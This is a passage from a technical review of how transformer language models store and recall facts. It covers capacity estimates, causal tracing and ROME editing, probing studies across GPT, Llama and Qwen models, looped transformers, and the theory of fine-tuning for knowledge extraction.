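$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}}$$

for a constant $C$, where $m$ is the layer's width. The margin is positive once $md$ exceeds a multiple of $F\log F$, so this layer also needs about $F \log F$ parameters. It needs more than a fixed number of bits for each, though, which adds another logarithmic factor to the total number of bits.

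A refined version, which fits the matrices by least squares, needed six to ten times as many parameters as trained layers, but at most three times as many when the layers had to work inside a transformer block. These constructions explain how the number of parameters can grow at the right rate, but not how gradient descent finds such efficient weights.

The paper's title refers to another result, that any feed-forward layer is equivalent to an outer-product memory over its hidden units, after a correction for how these units vary together. The equivalence also holds for an untrained layer, as long as the correction is well defined, so it can't show that training stores facts in this way.

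A capacity measured on perfect inputs can overstate how many facts a complete transformer can recall. Attention delivers a slightly wrong input when a prompt contains irrelevant tokens, and a layer with tiny margins will then give the wrong answer. Garcia and colleagues found that accuracy lagged until the smallest margin was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues stored the same facts with up to 32 times fewer parameters by rescaling clustered output vectors, but this made their constructed layers more sensitive to small changes in input, and so harder for a transformer to use.

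### Bits per parameter in trained models

Measurements on complete transformers avoid this problem, but their results depend on what researchers count as stored. The best-known figure, two bits per parameter, comes from the 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*. Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2-style models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on biographies of up to 10 million invented people. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored slightly more than two bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact appeared 100 times, the best models stored about one bit per parameter.

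They calculate the number of stored bits from the loss:

$$\frac{1}{P}\left[N\log_2\frac{N_0}{e^{\ell_1}} + N\log_2\frac{S_0}{e^{\ell_2}}\right].$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters, $N$ the number of people, $N_0$ the number of possible names and $S_0$ the number of possible combinations of attributes. $\ell_1$ is the loss on a person's name, and $\ell_2$ is the loss on all their attributes together. A complete set of attributes contains 47.6 bits of information. With 100,000 people, knowing which names exist adds about 10.6 bits per person.

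This measure counts partial knowledge. A model that narrows a person's university from 300 equally likely candidates to 30 scores 3.3 bits, even though it will usually name the wrong one. Its score on first-token accuracy or exact match would be almost zero.

Rounding the trained weights to eight bits barely changed capacity, so the models stored about one bit of facts for every four bits of weights. Rounding to four bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. Models without feed-forward layers still stored nearly two bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but after 100 times, models with those layers stored more than 1.5 times as much. Removing the layers therefore seems to slow learning rather than reduce capacity.

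Irrelevant text can reduce capacity much more. When it made up seven eighths of the training tokens and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. Adding a special token to the start of every useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. The figure of two bits per parameter therefore applies to clean, repetitive data, and a model trained on the web may store much less about any particular set of facts.

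Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) later found a higher figure of about 3.6 bits per parameter in GPT-style models, according to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026). They counted only what a model had memorised about its particular training data, excluding what it had learned in general. This includes more than facts about named people, so the higher figure doesn't show that the earlier one was wrong.

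Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on random bits instead of text. The data contained 100,000 sequences of 100 bits each, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law. A sequence counted as memorised if the model predicted at least 90% of its bits correctly, each from the bits before it. The number of memorised sequences grew in proportion to the number of parameters. One-layer models stored about 0.5 bits per parameter, and 12-layer models stored about one.

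The criterion is stricter than it looks, because even a perfect memory would average only about 92%. At the start of a sequence, the model can't yet identify which one it is reading, and telling 100,000 equally likely sequences apart takes about 17 bits. A sequence counts for all 100 bits if it passes the threshold and for none if it just misses. Training time also matters, because the loss was still falling slowly when training stopped, and a sequence of rank 10,000 had appeared only about 420 times in the longer runs.

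| Training data | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 1,000 appearances per fact | Any reduction in uncertainty about names and attributes | about 2 |
| Biographies, 100 appearances per fact | The same | about 1 |
| Data used by Morris and colleagues | Information specific to the training data | about 3.6 |
| Random binary sequences | 100 bits for every sequence above 90% accuracy | 0.5 to 1 |

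The figure of 0.72 bits for a linear memory isn't comparable with the others, because it leaves out the embeddings. The 64-dimensional model of Ravfogel and colleagues, which recalled 99% of its facts, stored about 1.2 bits per parameter, counting the subject embeddings, the output vectors and the feed-forward layer. That is within the range of the other measurements, although the model has only one layer.

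### What attention passes to the feed-forward layer

Nguyen and colleagues' main finding is that models get better at memorising as they train. Models usually learn rarer sequences later, and needed fewer presentations to learn them than to learn common ones. After 40,000 training steps, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new random ones. Accuracy fell to chance but then recovered much faster than it had first risen, and the largest one-layer model learned some of the new sequences after seeing them once. The old and new sequences have nothing in common, so the model must have learned something general about how to store them. The researchers call this meta-memorisation.

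Much of this skill seems to come from attention. In the one-layer models, many heads learned to read from a fixed set of positions, regardless of how much of the sequence the model had seen. The feed-forward layer therefore received similar information about a sequence at every point. To test how well this information identified a sequence, the researchers showed a model 1,000 new sequences and trained linear classifiers to tell them apart. Using the output of attention, the classifiers reached more than 80% accuracy early in training. Using the output of the feed-forward layer, their accuracy stayed well below 50% and later declined, presumably because that layer's function is to predict the next bit.

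The feed-forward layer stored new sequences more easily when the signal from attention was clearer. Nguyen and colleagues showed this by freezing attention at various stages of training and then training only the feed-forward layer on new sequences. They also combined the attention weights from the end of training with the feed-forward weights from just before the data changed. This hybrid recalled the original sequences better than chance, although the final model had forgotten them, so at least part of the specific content was in the feed-forward layer.

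This division of labour also affects how best to allocate a fixed number of parameters. In the one-layer models, performance was much worse when the feed-forward layer was narrower than the embedding dimension, but making it wider helped only slightly. Beyond that width, the limit may be how much information attention can deliver, which the capacity theorems for isolated layers don't account for.

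## Which parts of trained models carry the facts

Nguyen and colleagues could separate the roles of attention and the feed-forward layer because their models had one layer and learned random bits. A pretrained language model has dozens of layers, and its facts come from text that researchers often can't inspect. To find out which parts carry a fact, researchers interfere with the model's computation while it answers a question, or try to read the answer from its internal vectors.

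The three accounts lead to different predictions. If weight matrices store facts as associations, the vector at a name should contain little about the answer until it has passed through the layers that hold the association. If learned embeddings store the facts, the answer should be readable from that vector from the start, and later layers should only select it. If a model adds up token statistics, several partial contributions should sum to the right answer. These differences are less clear for names of several tokens, because Ravfogel and colleagues would then expect the list of objects to form in a later layer, where some lookup has to produce it.

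### Restoring, blocking and probing

One family of methods restores activations, the vectors that a model computes while it processes a prompt. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, call their version causal tracing. It runs the model three times:

1. The model processes a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record every activation.
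2. They add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" and run the model again, which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but put back one recorded activation, at a single position and layer.

The effect of that activation is

$$P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle}).$$

A large effect from restoring an activation shows that it carries information later layers can turn into the answer, but doesn't show which weights store the fact. For example, restoring the name's input embeddings would bring back the whole answer no matter how the model stores the fact. A variant called activation patching copies in activations from a prompt about another subject instead of adding noise.

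Researchers can also test a step by blocking it. They set some attention weights to zero to stop information passing between two positions, or they zero the output of a whole attention or feed-forward layer. If the answer becomes less likely, it depended on that step, though the step may only have prepared the input for a lookup somewhere else. If nothing changes, another part of the model may have taken over, or the information may already have passed between the positions in an earlier layer.

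A linear probe is a linear map trained to predict the object from an internal vector. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted such maps to the embeddings of their synthetic models. The model may not use the information that a probe finds, and with real facts the probe may also guess from regularities, such as the link between surnames and countries. A cruder method, which needs no training, is to treat an intermediate vector as the model's final output and see which tokens score highest. This method is least reliable in early layers.

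### Feed-forward layers as memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) proposed treating a feed-forward layer as a memory with one entry per hidden unit. Each row of the first matrix is a key that responds to a pattern in the input, and the corresponding row of the second is a value that favours the tokens likely to follow that pattern. Researchers still describe the layer this way, as in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). But the description fits any two-layer network, including the selector of Ravfogel and colleagues, so it doesn't show by itself that the layer stores facts.

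Meng and colleagues obtained more specific evidence by applying causal tracing to 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the correct object by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. When they held the feed-forward outputs at their noisy values, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped. So the feed-forward layers apparently have to process the subject's name before the model can use it.

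The position of the effect also limits what the model can be looking up. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the relation comes after the name, and a transformer's activations depend only on earlier text. The lookup at "Needle" therefore can't depend on the relation, and has to return properties that would help answer many questions. Meng and colleagues propose such a lookup, in which the middle layers output what the model has memorised about the subject and attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. This associative memory is closer to Nichani and colleagues' attention-only construction, in which "Japan" maps to the sum of Tokyo and yen, than to their feed-forward construction, which looks up a subject and a relation together. The proposal also fits Ravfogel and colleagues' suggestion that a list of objects forms in the middle of a deep model.

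### Editing a fact and finding it

Meng and colleagues tested their hypothesis by writing new facts into a single feed-forward layer. Their method, ROME, treats the layer's second matrix, $V^\top$, as a linear associative memory. The key $k_*$ is the average vector of hidden units when the model reads the subject's last token. The value $v_*$ is an output vector, found by gradient descent, that makes the model give the new object. ROME then changes the matrix to

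$$\hat V^\top = V^\top + \frac{\left(v_* - V^\top k_*\right)\left(C^{-1}k_*\right)^\top}{\left(C^{-1}k_*\right)^\top k_*},$$

where $C$ describes how the hidden units vary together on Wikipedia text. Multiplying by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes in proportion to $k_*^\top C^{-1} k$, which is the interference of an outer-product memory after a correction for correlated keys.

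On a benchmark of 10,000 statements, GPT-2 XL gave the new object 99.8% of the time after a ROME edit and 99.6% of the time after fine-tuning one layer. Fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights could change still reached 92.3%, but the edit carried over to only 47.2% of paraphrases, a weakness that ROME largely avoids. This shows that a middle layer can hold an association that works across wordings, but not whether the original fact was stored in that layer.

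*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits work best in the layers where tracing finds the fact, as they should if an edit works by overwriting the stored fact. The test used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative ($-0.13$), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

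ROME's average scores were above 96% in every layer tested except the last. This left little variation to explain within a layer, but Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods, models and data sets. A simple explanation is that each layer adds its output to the vector at the name, so an edit can add a strong signal for the new object at any layer before attention reads that vector. Such an edit would work under all three accounts, so its success is hardly evidence for any of them.

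### From a name to a list of properties

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model gets from the name to one particular answer. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

Researchers blocked attention from the last position to other parts of the prompt, several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the remaining words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the largest drop came from blocking earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject does.

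By that point, the vector at the name's last token contains a good deal about the subject. For the American football player Joe Montana, the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "Football". In the upper layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, after common words were removed. Zeroing the early feed-forward layers cut this share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. The measure is loose, since a word on a Wikipedia page may be unrelated to any fact the model knows, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

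The answer itself ranked only about 1,000th in this list, on average, just before attention extracted it. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer then produced an output whose top token was the final answer. Feed-forward layers did so for 31.3% of them.

These results favour a combination of two accounts, in which early feed-forward layers look up a list and a later component selects from it. The selector is mostly attention here, as in the version of Ravfogel and colleagues' proof that has no feed-forward layer. But the attention heads may also store facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head's weights scored highest for one of the name's tokens. The attention-only construction of Nichani and colleagues predicts such mappings. The test is approximate because it applies the head's weights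 to raw token embeddings, whereas the head normally receives vectors to which earlier layers have added information.

### Athletes and their sports in Pythia-2.8B

In a 2023 series of posts called *Fact Finding*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind traced in more detail how one model, Pythia-2.8B, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They chose 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. The prompt began with the example of Tiger Woods and golf. They simplified the model step by step, checking after each step how often it still gave the right sport.

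Their final account has three stages, with layers counted from zero. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the tokens of the name at its last token. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn this combination into a vector that contains the sport. Attention heads, especially one in layer 16, then read the sport from that vector.

The researchers replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with a linear classifier built from that head's weights and the output vectors of the three sports, which lowered accuracy from 100% to 98%. They also removed the text before the name and all attention from layer 2 onwards. Accuracy was still 85% using the feed-forward layers up to layer 6, and 94% using those up to layer 15. For names of two tokens, they could replace the first two layers with a sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, which lowered accuracy modestly.

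This is the clearest case of an associative memory in a pretrained model. It resembles the feed-forward construction of Nichani and colleagues, with a first name and a surname in place of the subject and relation. Attention brings the two tokens together, and the feed-forward layers respond to the combination. Such combinations would be hard to explain by only adding up each token's score. Ravfogel and colleagues' account fits the last stage, where a linear map can read out the answer, but the input embeddings don't contain the list.

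The task covers only one relation, so it can't show how the model picks an athlete's sport rather than, say, his team. It also requires very little information, at most 1.6 bits per athlete.

An additive mechanism may help select the right kind of answer. In *Summing Up the Facts* (2024), Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda found that several mechanisms contribute to recall. Each may be too weak to produce the answer by itself, but their contributions to the correct answer add up. The Google DeepMind team suggests that the golf example in their prompt works this way, by raising the scores of all sports, so that the name only has to raise one sport above the others.

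This supports the additive accounts, both the attention-only construction and the token scores of Wang and colleagues. But a model can't get swapped objects like those of Anna and Ben right just by adding up contributions. It also needs at least one mechanism that depends on both the subject and the relation.

### The role of attention in Qwen

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-style models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the main tests on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 prompts that the models answered correctly. They concluded that Qwen-based models recall facts mainly through early attention layers.

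Two of the three tests support this conclusion. In the smaller Qwen2.5 models, restoring early attention outputs at the subject's last token had an unusually large effect. Zeroing five adjacent early attention layers also sharply reduced the number of subject-related words among the top 50 tokens. DeepSeek models built on Qwen mostly behaved like Qwen, while one built on Llama behaved like Llama.

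Their other test points in the opposite direction. They restored a clean activation but held either the attention output or the feed-forward output at its noisy value, in the layers where its effect was most concentrated. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, holding the attention output removed 8% of the benefit of restoration, while holding the feed-forward output removed 84%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 11% and 89%. Choe and colleagues regard this test as unreliable for attention, because information can take other routes when one is blocked.

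The results could also be explained by early attention delivering information about the name and the feed-forward layers looking up the facts. Restoring attention would then help by letting later layers work again, and blocking it would hurt by depriving the lookup of its input. In Pythia-2.8B, removing attention in layer 0 or layer 1 was catastrophic for recalling sports, even though the feed-forward layers did the lookup.

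Choe and colleagues checked whether joining the tokens of a name could explain the pattern by repeating the restoring test with single-token subjects. Early attention still had a larger effect in Qwen than in GPT models. That counts against the simplest version of this explanation, and some Qwen heads may well store associations. But attention could also pass on or amplify information about who the subject is without adding any facts.

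The distinction between model families is not sharp. Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention in the blocking test, as did GPT-2 Large in the restoring test. Across the larger set of Qwen models, both kinds of layer had substantial effects. Neither feed-forward layer width, the number or type of attention heads, nor vocabulary size explained the differences.

If Qwen does store more facts in attention, that would be consistent with the associative account, since Nichani and colleagues prove that either component can hold them. The token-statistics account also places its score table in attention's matrices. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B recalled the same invented biographies about equally well, so a difference in mechanism need not affect what a model can recall.

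### Several routes to the same fact

All these studies look for the layers that matter on average. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) instead looks for the layers needed to recall each fact. It uses 2,000 prompts per model, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

They first froze the vectors at Merkel's name from a given layer onwards and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German". Then they tried to skip as many of the earlier layers as possible. In a skipped layer, the name's position received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need that layer to process Merkel's name. This left a minimal path, from which no layer could be dropped.

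| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average last layer of the path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Facts with a second, different path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average last layer of the second path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Retrieving most facts took several layers. The average path skipped few layers, using about 4.9 of the first 5.6 in Llama and 7 of the first 9 in Qwen. Two thirds of the Llama paths skipped none.

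The second paths are more surprising. Hochman and colleagues found them by letting the search continue into deeper layers. These paths skipped far more layers than the first ones. For about a third of the prompts, the researchers could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. Their search was greedy, so there may be many more paths. They don't know whether a model uses the deeper paths when it runs normally.

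The last vector on a path sometimes lacked information the model needed. When later layers received only this vector, and all earlier ones received activations for the other person, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In about half of the Llama paths and 64% of the Qwen paths, at least one layer had to pass information from the name to later positions. So for many facts, it is too simple to say that the model completes a list and then reads it once.

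These findings count against the literal version of the learned-embedding account, in which the input embedding already contains the answer. If that were true, nearly every path would be empty. The findings fit associative memories spread over several layers. Meng and colleagues had proposed that middle layers accumulate information and that any of them could store a given fact. An additive mechanism with more contributions than it needs would also produce several paths, particularly because the test only requires the right answer to rank first. A path that retrieves only part of what the model knows about Merkel may still rank "German" first.

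Hochman and colleagues also suggest an explanation for Hase and colleagues' results. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there. However, Hochman and colleagues' method treats each layer as a unit, so it can't separate the contributions of attention and the feed-forward part.

### Reading objects from a subject's vector

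Ravfogel and colleagues tested their own account on Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-14B, two Llama models and Microsoft's Phi-4. They collected well-documented facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. For each relation and layer, they trained a linear probe to turn the vector at the subject's last token into the output vector of the answer's first token. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by its similarity to the result, using subjects that the probe had not seen. The score is the mean reciprocal rank: an answer in first place counts as 1, in second place as 1/2, and so on. The averages over the five models were as follows:

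| Subjects | Input embeddings | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.39 | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.29 | 0.44 |

The best layer was usually in the second half of the model. On T-REx, a benchmark of facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata, the probes ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. That test included only facts the model had learned.

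A linear map can therefore find many objects in the subject's vector, as the learned-embedding account predicts. But a matrix memory that maps a subject to the sum of its objects would produce the same kind of vector, so the probes don't show whether the objects were listed in the embeddings or came from a lookup. The rise from the input embeddings to later layers favours a lookup for at least part of the information.

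Even the scores for the input embeddings may overstate how much they store, because a name often suggests a person's gender, language or country of birth. These were among the easier relations, while the correct place of birth in T-REx ranked first only 30% to 40% of the time. Running the same probes on invented names would show how much of the scores comes from such clues. Ravfogel and colleagues also point out that their evidence from pretrained models is correlational. In their synthetic tests of the selector, they changed the vectors to see whether the answers changed, but they didn't do this with the pretrained models.

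The probes peak in much later layers than those where the paths of Hochman and colleagues end. The two results are compatible because a path can end as soon as the rest of the model can use the vector, while a probe works only when the object is in a form that resembles the object's output vector. Similarly, in Pythia-2.8B, later feed-forward layers seemed to strengthen the signal for the sport after earlier ones had retrieved it.

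### When facts become readable in looped transformers

In an ordinary transformer, every layer has its own weights, so a fact may become readable only in late layers because it is stored there. A looped transformer rules out this explanation because it runs the same block of layers several times, so every pass has access to the same stored facts.

Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Stored Facts Become Available in Looped Transformers?*, trained small models of this kind on biographies of 20,000 to 100,000 invented people. The models ran a block of 11 layers four or eight times, and training counted only the loss after the last pass. After each pass $t$, the researchers measured how many bits of an attribute they could read:

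$$M(t) = \log_2 K - \text{CE}(t),$$

where $K$ is the number of possible values and $\text{CE}(t)$ is the cross-entropy in bits when the model's own output layer reads the current vector. A linear map, trained on other people's biographies, first translated the vector into a form that this layer could read.

All the models ended with almost exactly the same number of readable bits, but they took longer to get there when there were more people to memorize. The four-pass models needed about 2.0 passes to reach 95% of their final value with 20,000 people, 3.0 with 50,000 and 3.8 with 100,000. The eight-pass models needed 3.9, 5.5 and 6.7. With 100,000 people, the reading after the first pass was worse than a uniform guess.

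The vocabulary had only about 5,000 tokens, far fewer than there were people, so no input embedding could belong to one person. The block's weights had to turn combinations of name tokens into facts, which favours an associative memory over storage in the input embeddings. A further experiment counts against the idea that a fuller memory needs more passes to remove interference. Massoli and colleagues counted the loss after every pass and gave each pass its own normalisation before the output layer. Nearly all the information was then readable after the first pass in all eight settings they tried, so one pass was enough for the lookup, and the delay came from how they had trained the models.

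The depth at which a fact becomes readable is therefore poor evidence of where a model stores it. Training also scores only the final output of an ordinary language model, so it puts no particular pressure on earlier layers to make the answer readable.

After the first pass, differences between people explained most of the variation in the vectors, and differences between answers emerged in later passes. For people absent from the training data, the vectors separated individuals just as well but did not group them by answer. A probe's success in telling people apart is therefore not evidence that the model has stored facts about them.

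Massoli and colleagues also studied chained questions in a looped model released by other researchers, which runs a block of four layers six times. The prompt gave a starting entity and ten relations, and the model had to find each intermediate entity from facts in its weights. Probes could read the intermediate entities in the order of the chain. To test whether the model used them, the researchers replaced only the part of a vector that encoded the current entity, taking the new part from another chain. In 79% to 99% of cases, the final answer changed to the one the new entity implied. From the second pass onwards, random replacements of the same size were 68 to 82 percentage points less effective. When the new part encoded the same entity, reached through different relations, the answer stayed the same more than 99% of the time.

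This favours the one of Ravfogel and colleagues' two constructions for chained questions that looks up each entity in turn. In the other construction, the first entity's embedding holds all the final answers, so the model only has to narrow them down and does not need to look up the entities in between.

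## Why a stored fact may not be retrieved

A model can contain a fact and still fail to answer a question about it. Pre-training may sometimes store the fact in a form that the model can't retrieve to answer questions. In other cases, the model can retrieve the fact but hasn't learned to do so when the prompt is a question. Training on more questions can fix the second problem, but often not the first.

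### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated the problem in 2023 with their invented biographies. They pre-trained a model on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller, specialised data set) on questions about half of them, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

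With one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of more than 99% of the objects in the biographies. After fine-tuning, it could also answer nearly all of the half of the questions it had trained on. But its accuracy on the other half of the questions averaged only 9.7%. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because these always came directly after the name. A model with 682 million parameters failed too, even after 1,350 passes through the biographies. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, since low-rank fine-tuning, which changes the weights much less, hardly improved the results.

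Accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies with different wordings and sentence orders. It rose only to 41% when the wording varied but the order stayed fixed. Shuffling the same six sentences five times gave 70%, compared with 4.4% for a single shuffle. Shuffling leaves each person's templates unchanged, so Wang and colleagues' explanation that varied templates make a template's words less informative can't account for its effect.

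Linear probes suggest a better explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li tried to read each object from the model's final layer at six points in a biography. When the model was trained on one biography per person, the probes identified the employer about 2% of the time, no better than guessing, until the word just before the employer. At that word, they were right almost every time. When it was trained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probes identified nearly every object as soon as the model had read the name.

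The model trained on one biography per person had apparently learned something like "born on October 2, 1996, studied at MIT, therefore works at Meta". That is enough to recite a biography, where the earlier facts are always present, but a question gives only the name, and the model can't retrieve the employer from that alone. In terms of an associative memory, pre-training had stored the employer with the earlier facts as its key instead of the name.

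Mixing questions about half of the people into pre-training avoided much of the problem. Accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography per person. The model first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies. Including several varied biographies of some people also helped the model answer questions about people who had only one.

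### From the question format to the answer

*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) analyses both training stages mathematically. Each pre-training sentence consists of a context token, a subject, a template and an object. The templates are single tokens that all express the same relation. A frequent fact appears with $K$ of the $T$ templates, and a rare fact with one. Pre-training teaches the model to predict every token except the subject, so it must predict "was born in" after "Anna" as well as "Paris" after "Anna was born in". A question contains only the subject and a format token that never occurs in pre-training.

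The model has one attention head and a feed-forward layer in which every output token $i$ has its own $m$ units:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[w_{i,k}^\top \tilde x\right]_+ .$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the output of attention plus the last token's embedding, $\lambda$ is a constant, and $[\cdot]_+$ again replaces negative numbers with zero. All embeddings are orthogonal.

Xu and Chen prove that pre-training with a learning rate that falls in three steps brings the loss close to its minimum. Training reduces the attention weight on the context token to at most $1/d$ and gives the subject and template similar weights. The feed-forward layer stores the rest of what the model learns. After "Anna was born in", it raises the score of "Paris". After "Anna" alone, it gives about equal probability to the $K$ templates that occurred with her name. The minimum loss isn't zero,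 because any of these templates can come next.

A question about Anna brings these two tendencies into conflict. The units for "Paris" respond partly to "Anna", which raises that answer's score. But the units for her templates also respond to "Anna", and the model learned in pre-training to continue her name with a template. Before fine-tuning, it would therefore tend to answer with something like "was born in".

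Xu and Chen describe fine-tuning as turning the question format into a trigger for what the model learned in pre-training. In their proofs, the trigger works by suppression. With $M$ fine-tuned facts, one step of gradient descent changes the format token's effect on the scores in proportion to

$$-\frac{1}{T}\ \text{ for a template}, \qquad +\frac{1}{M}\ \text{ for the object of a fine-tuned fact}.$$

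Each template belongs to a fraction $K/T$ of the fine-tuned facts, and the model gives it a probability of about $1/K$ for each of them, so the average error is $1/T$. Each object is the answer to only one of the $M$ questions, a fraction $1/M$. With 1,000 questions and 100 templates, the format token therefore suppresses each template ten times as strongly as it promotes each object. The same token appears in every question, so it also suppresses the templates of people who weren't in the fine-tuning data, which leaves the right answer with the highest score.

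Too much fine-tuning can undo this. The small increases for the fine-tuned objects add up until the format token favours those objects regardless of who the question is about. In experiments with the one-layer model, accuracy on new questions could fall after many steps, so stopping early helped.

### How many facts fine-tuning must cover

The format token learns to suppress a template only if at least one fine-tuned fact appeared with it in pre-training. If each fact uses $K$ of the $T$ templates at random, the chance that a given template remains uncovered is

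$$\left(1 - \frac{K}{T}\right)^M .$$

If each fact has 5 templates out of 100, the chance that a given template is still uncovered is 36% after fine-tuning on 20 facts and 0.6% after 100. A new fact has five templates of its own, and any uncovered template among them can outrank the answer. All five are covered about 11% of the time after 20 facts and 97% of the time after 100. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't need to include every fact, only enough to cover the templates.

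The theorem's own guarantee is much weaker. If $M$ is at least a constant multiple of $T$, it bounds the error rate by

$$T\exp\left(-\frac{MK^2}{2T^2}\right).$$

For the same example with 100 facts, this bound is 88, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed one. The bound falls below one only after about 3,700 facts, partly because the proof requires every template to occur at least half as often as expected. Xu and Chen also prove that the error rate stays above a constant if $MK/T$ is small enough. For example, ten facts with five templates each can cover at most 50 of 100 templates, so many answers must fail.

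The theorem requires more facts for low-rank fine-tuning, in proportion to $mT^2$. Xu and Chen think this requirement is too strict. In their experiments with 30 templates, full and low-rank fine-tuning differed by at most one percentage point, and both reached 100% with 40 facts.

The covering condition does not explain the failures that Allen-Zhu and Li found. They fine-tuned on 50,000 people, each described with one of about 50 templates per relation. The theorem bounds the error rate at about 0.2% for these numbers, but the measured rate was about 90%. The surrounding text probably explains the difference. In the theory, the context is one fixed token, so the model can link the object only to the subject and the template. In a biography, the model can also link the object to the birth date or the university, and suppressing templates won't remove those links.

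### Tests on GPT-2 and Llama

Xu and Chen tested their predictions on data that followed the theory exactly, using the one-layer model and a 12-layer GPT-2. In both models, accuracy on new questions rose with the number of templates per fact and the number of fine-tuned facts, and fell with the total number of templates. This agreement is encouraging because GPT-2 has many more ways to store these facts than the one-layer model, but it covers only the direction of each effect.

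They also pre-trained GPT-2 on films and their directors from PopQA, a collection of questions about popular and obscure subjects. The sentences used several wordings, such as "was directed by" and "was helmed by". Again, using more wordings per film and fine-tuning on more films improved accuracy on films that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

The last test used Llama-3.2-1B, a model with ordinary pre-training. It answered 26.4% of new questions exactly right after fine-tuning on questions about the capitals of well-known places, compared with 20.9% after fine-tuning on little-known places. Xu and Chen measured fame by Wikipedia page views and treat it as a sign that a fact appeared in more wordings. But famous places also appear more often, and an older theory predicts the same result from frequency alone.

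A test on short sentences without context suggests that the feed-forward layer is essential here. With 1,000 subjects and 50 dimensions, a model with only attention reached a loss of 5.59, far above the minimum of 0.80, whereas one with fixed, uniform attention and a feed-forward layer came very close to the minimum. The attention-only model probably did poorly because attention has few parameters in 50 dimensions, since the capacity results of Nichani and colleagues show that attention can store facts too. Attention became necessary once the model had to filter out a context token.

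### Fine-tuning on little-known facts

*Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) proposes the older theory, that fine-tuning on little-known facts teaches a model to ignore the subject of a question. Asked for a person's occupation, the model can either use what it has stored about that person or give a common occupation, such as "actor". If the stored fact is weak, the common answer works better during fine-tuning, and the model may continue to give common answers even for people whose occupations it has stored strongly.

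Ghosal and colleagues use a model with one attention head and no feed-forward layer. A question consists of a subject $s$ and a token $p$ for the relation, and the value matrix $W_V$ stores the facts. They define a fact's salience as the score that the right object gets from the subject alone, and show that under certain conditions salience grows at least in proportion to how often the fact appears in pre-training.

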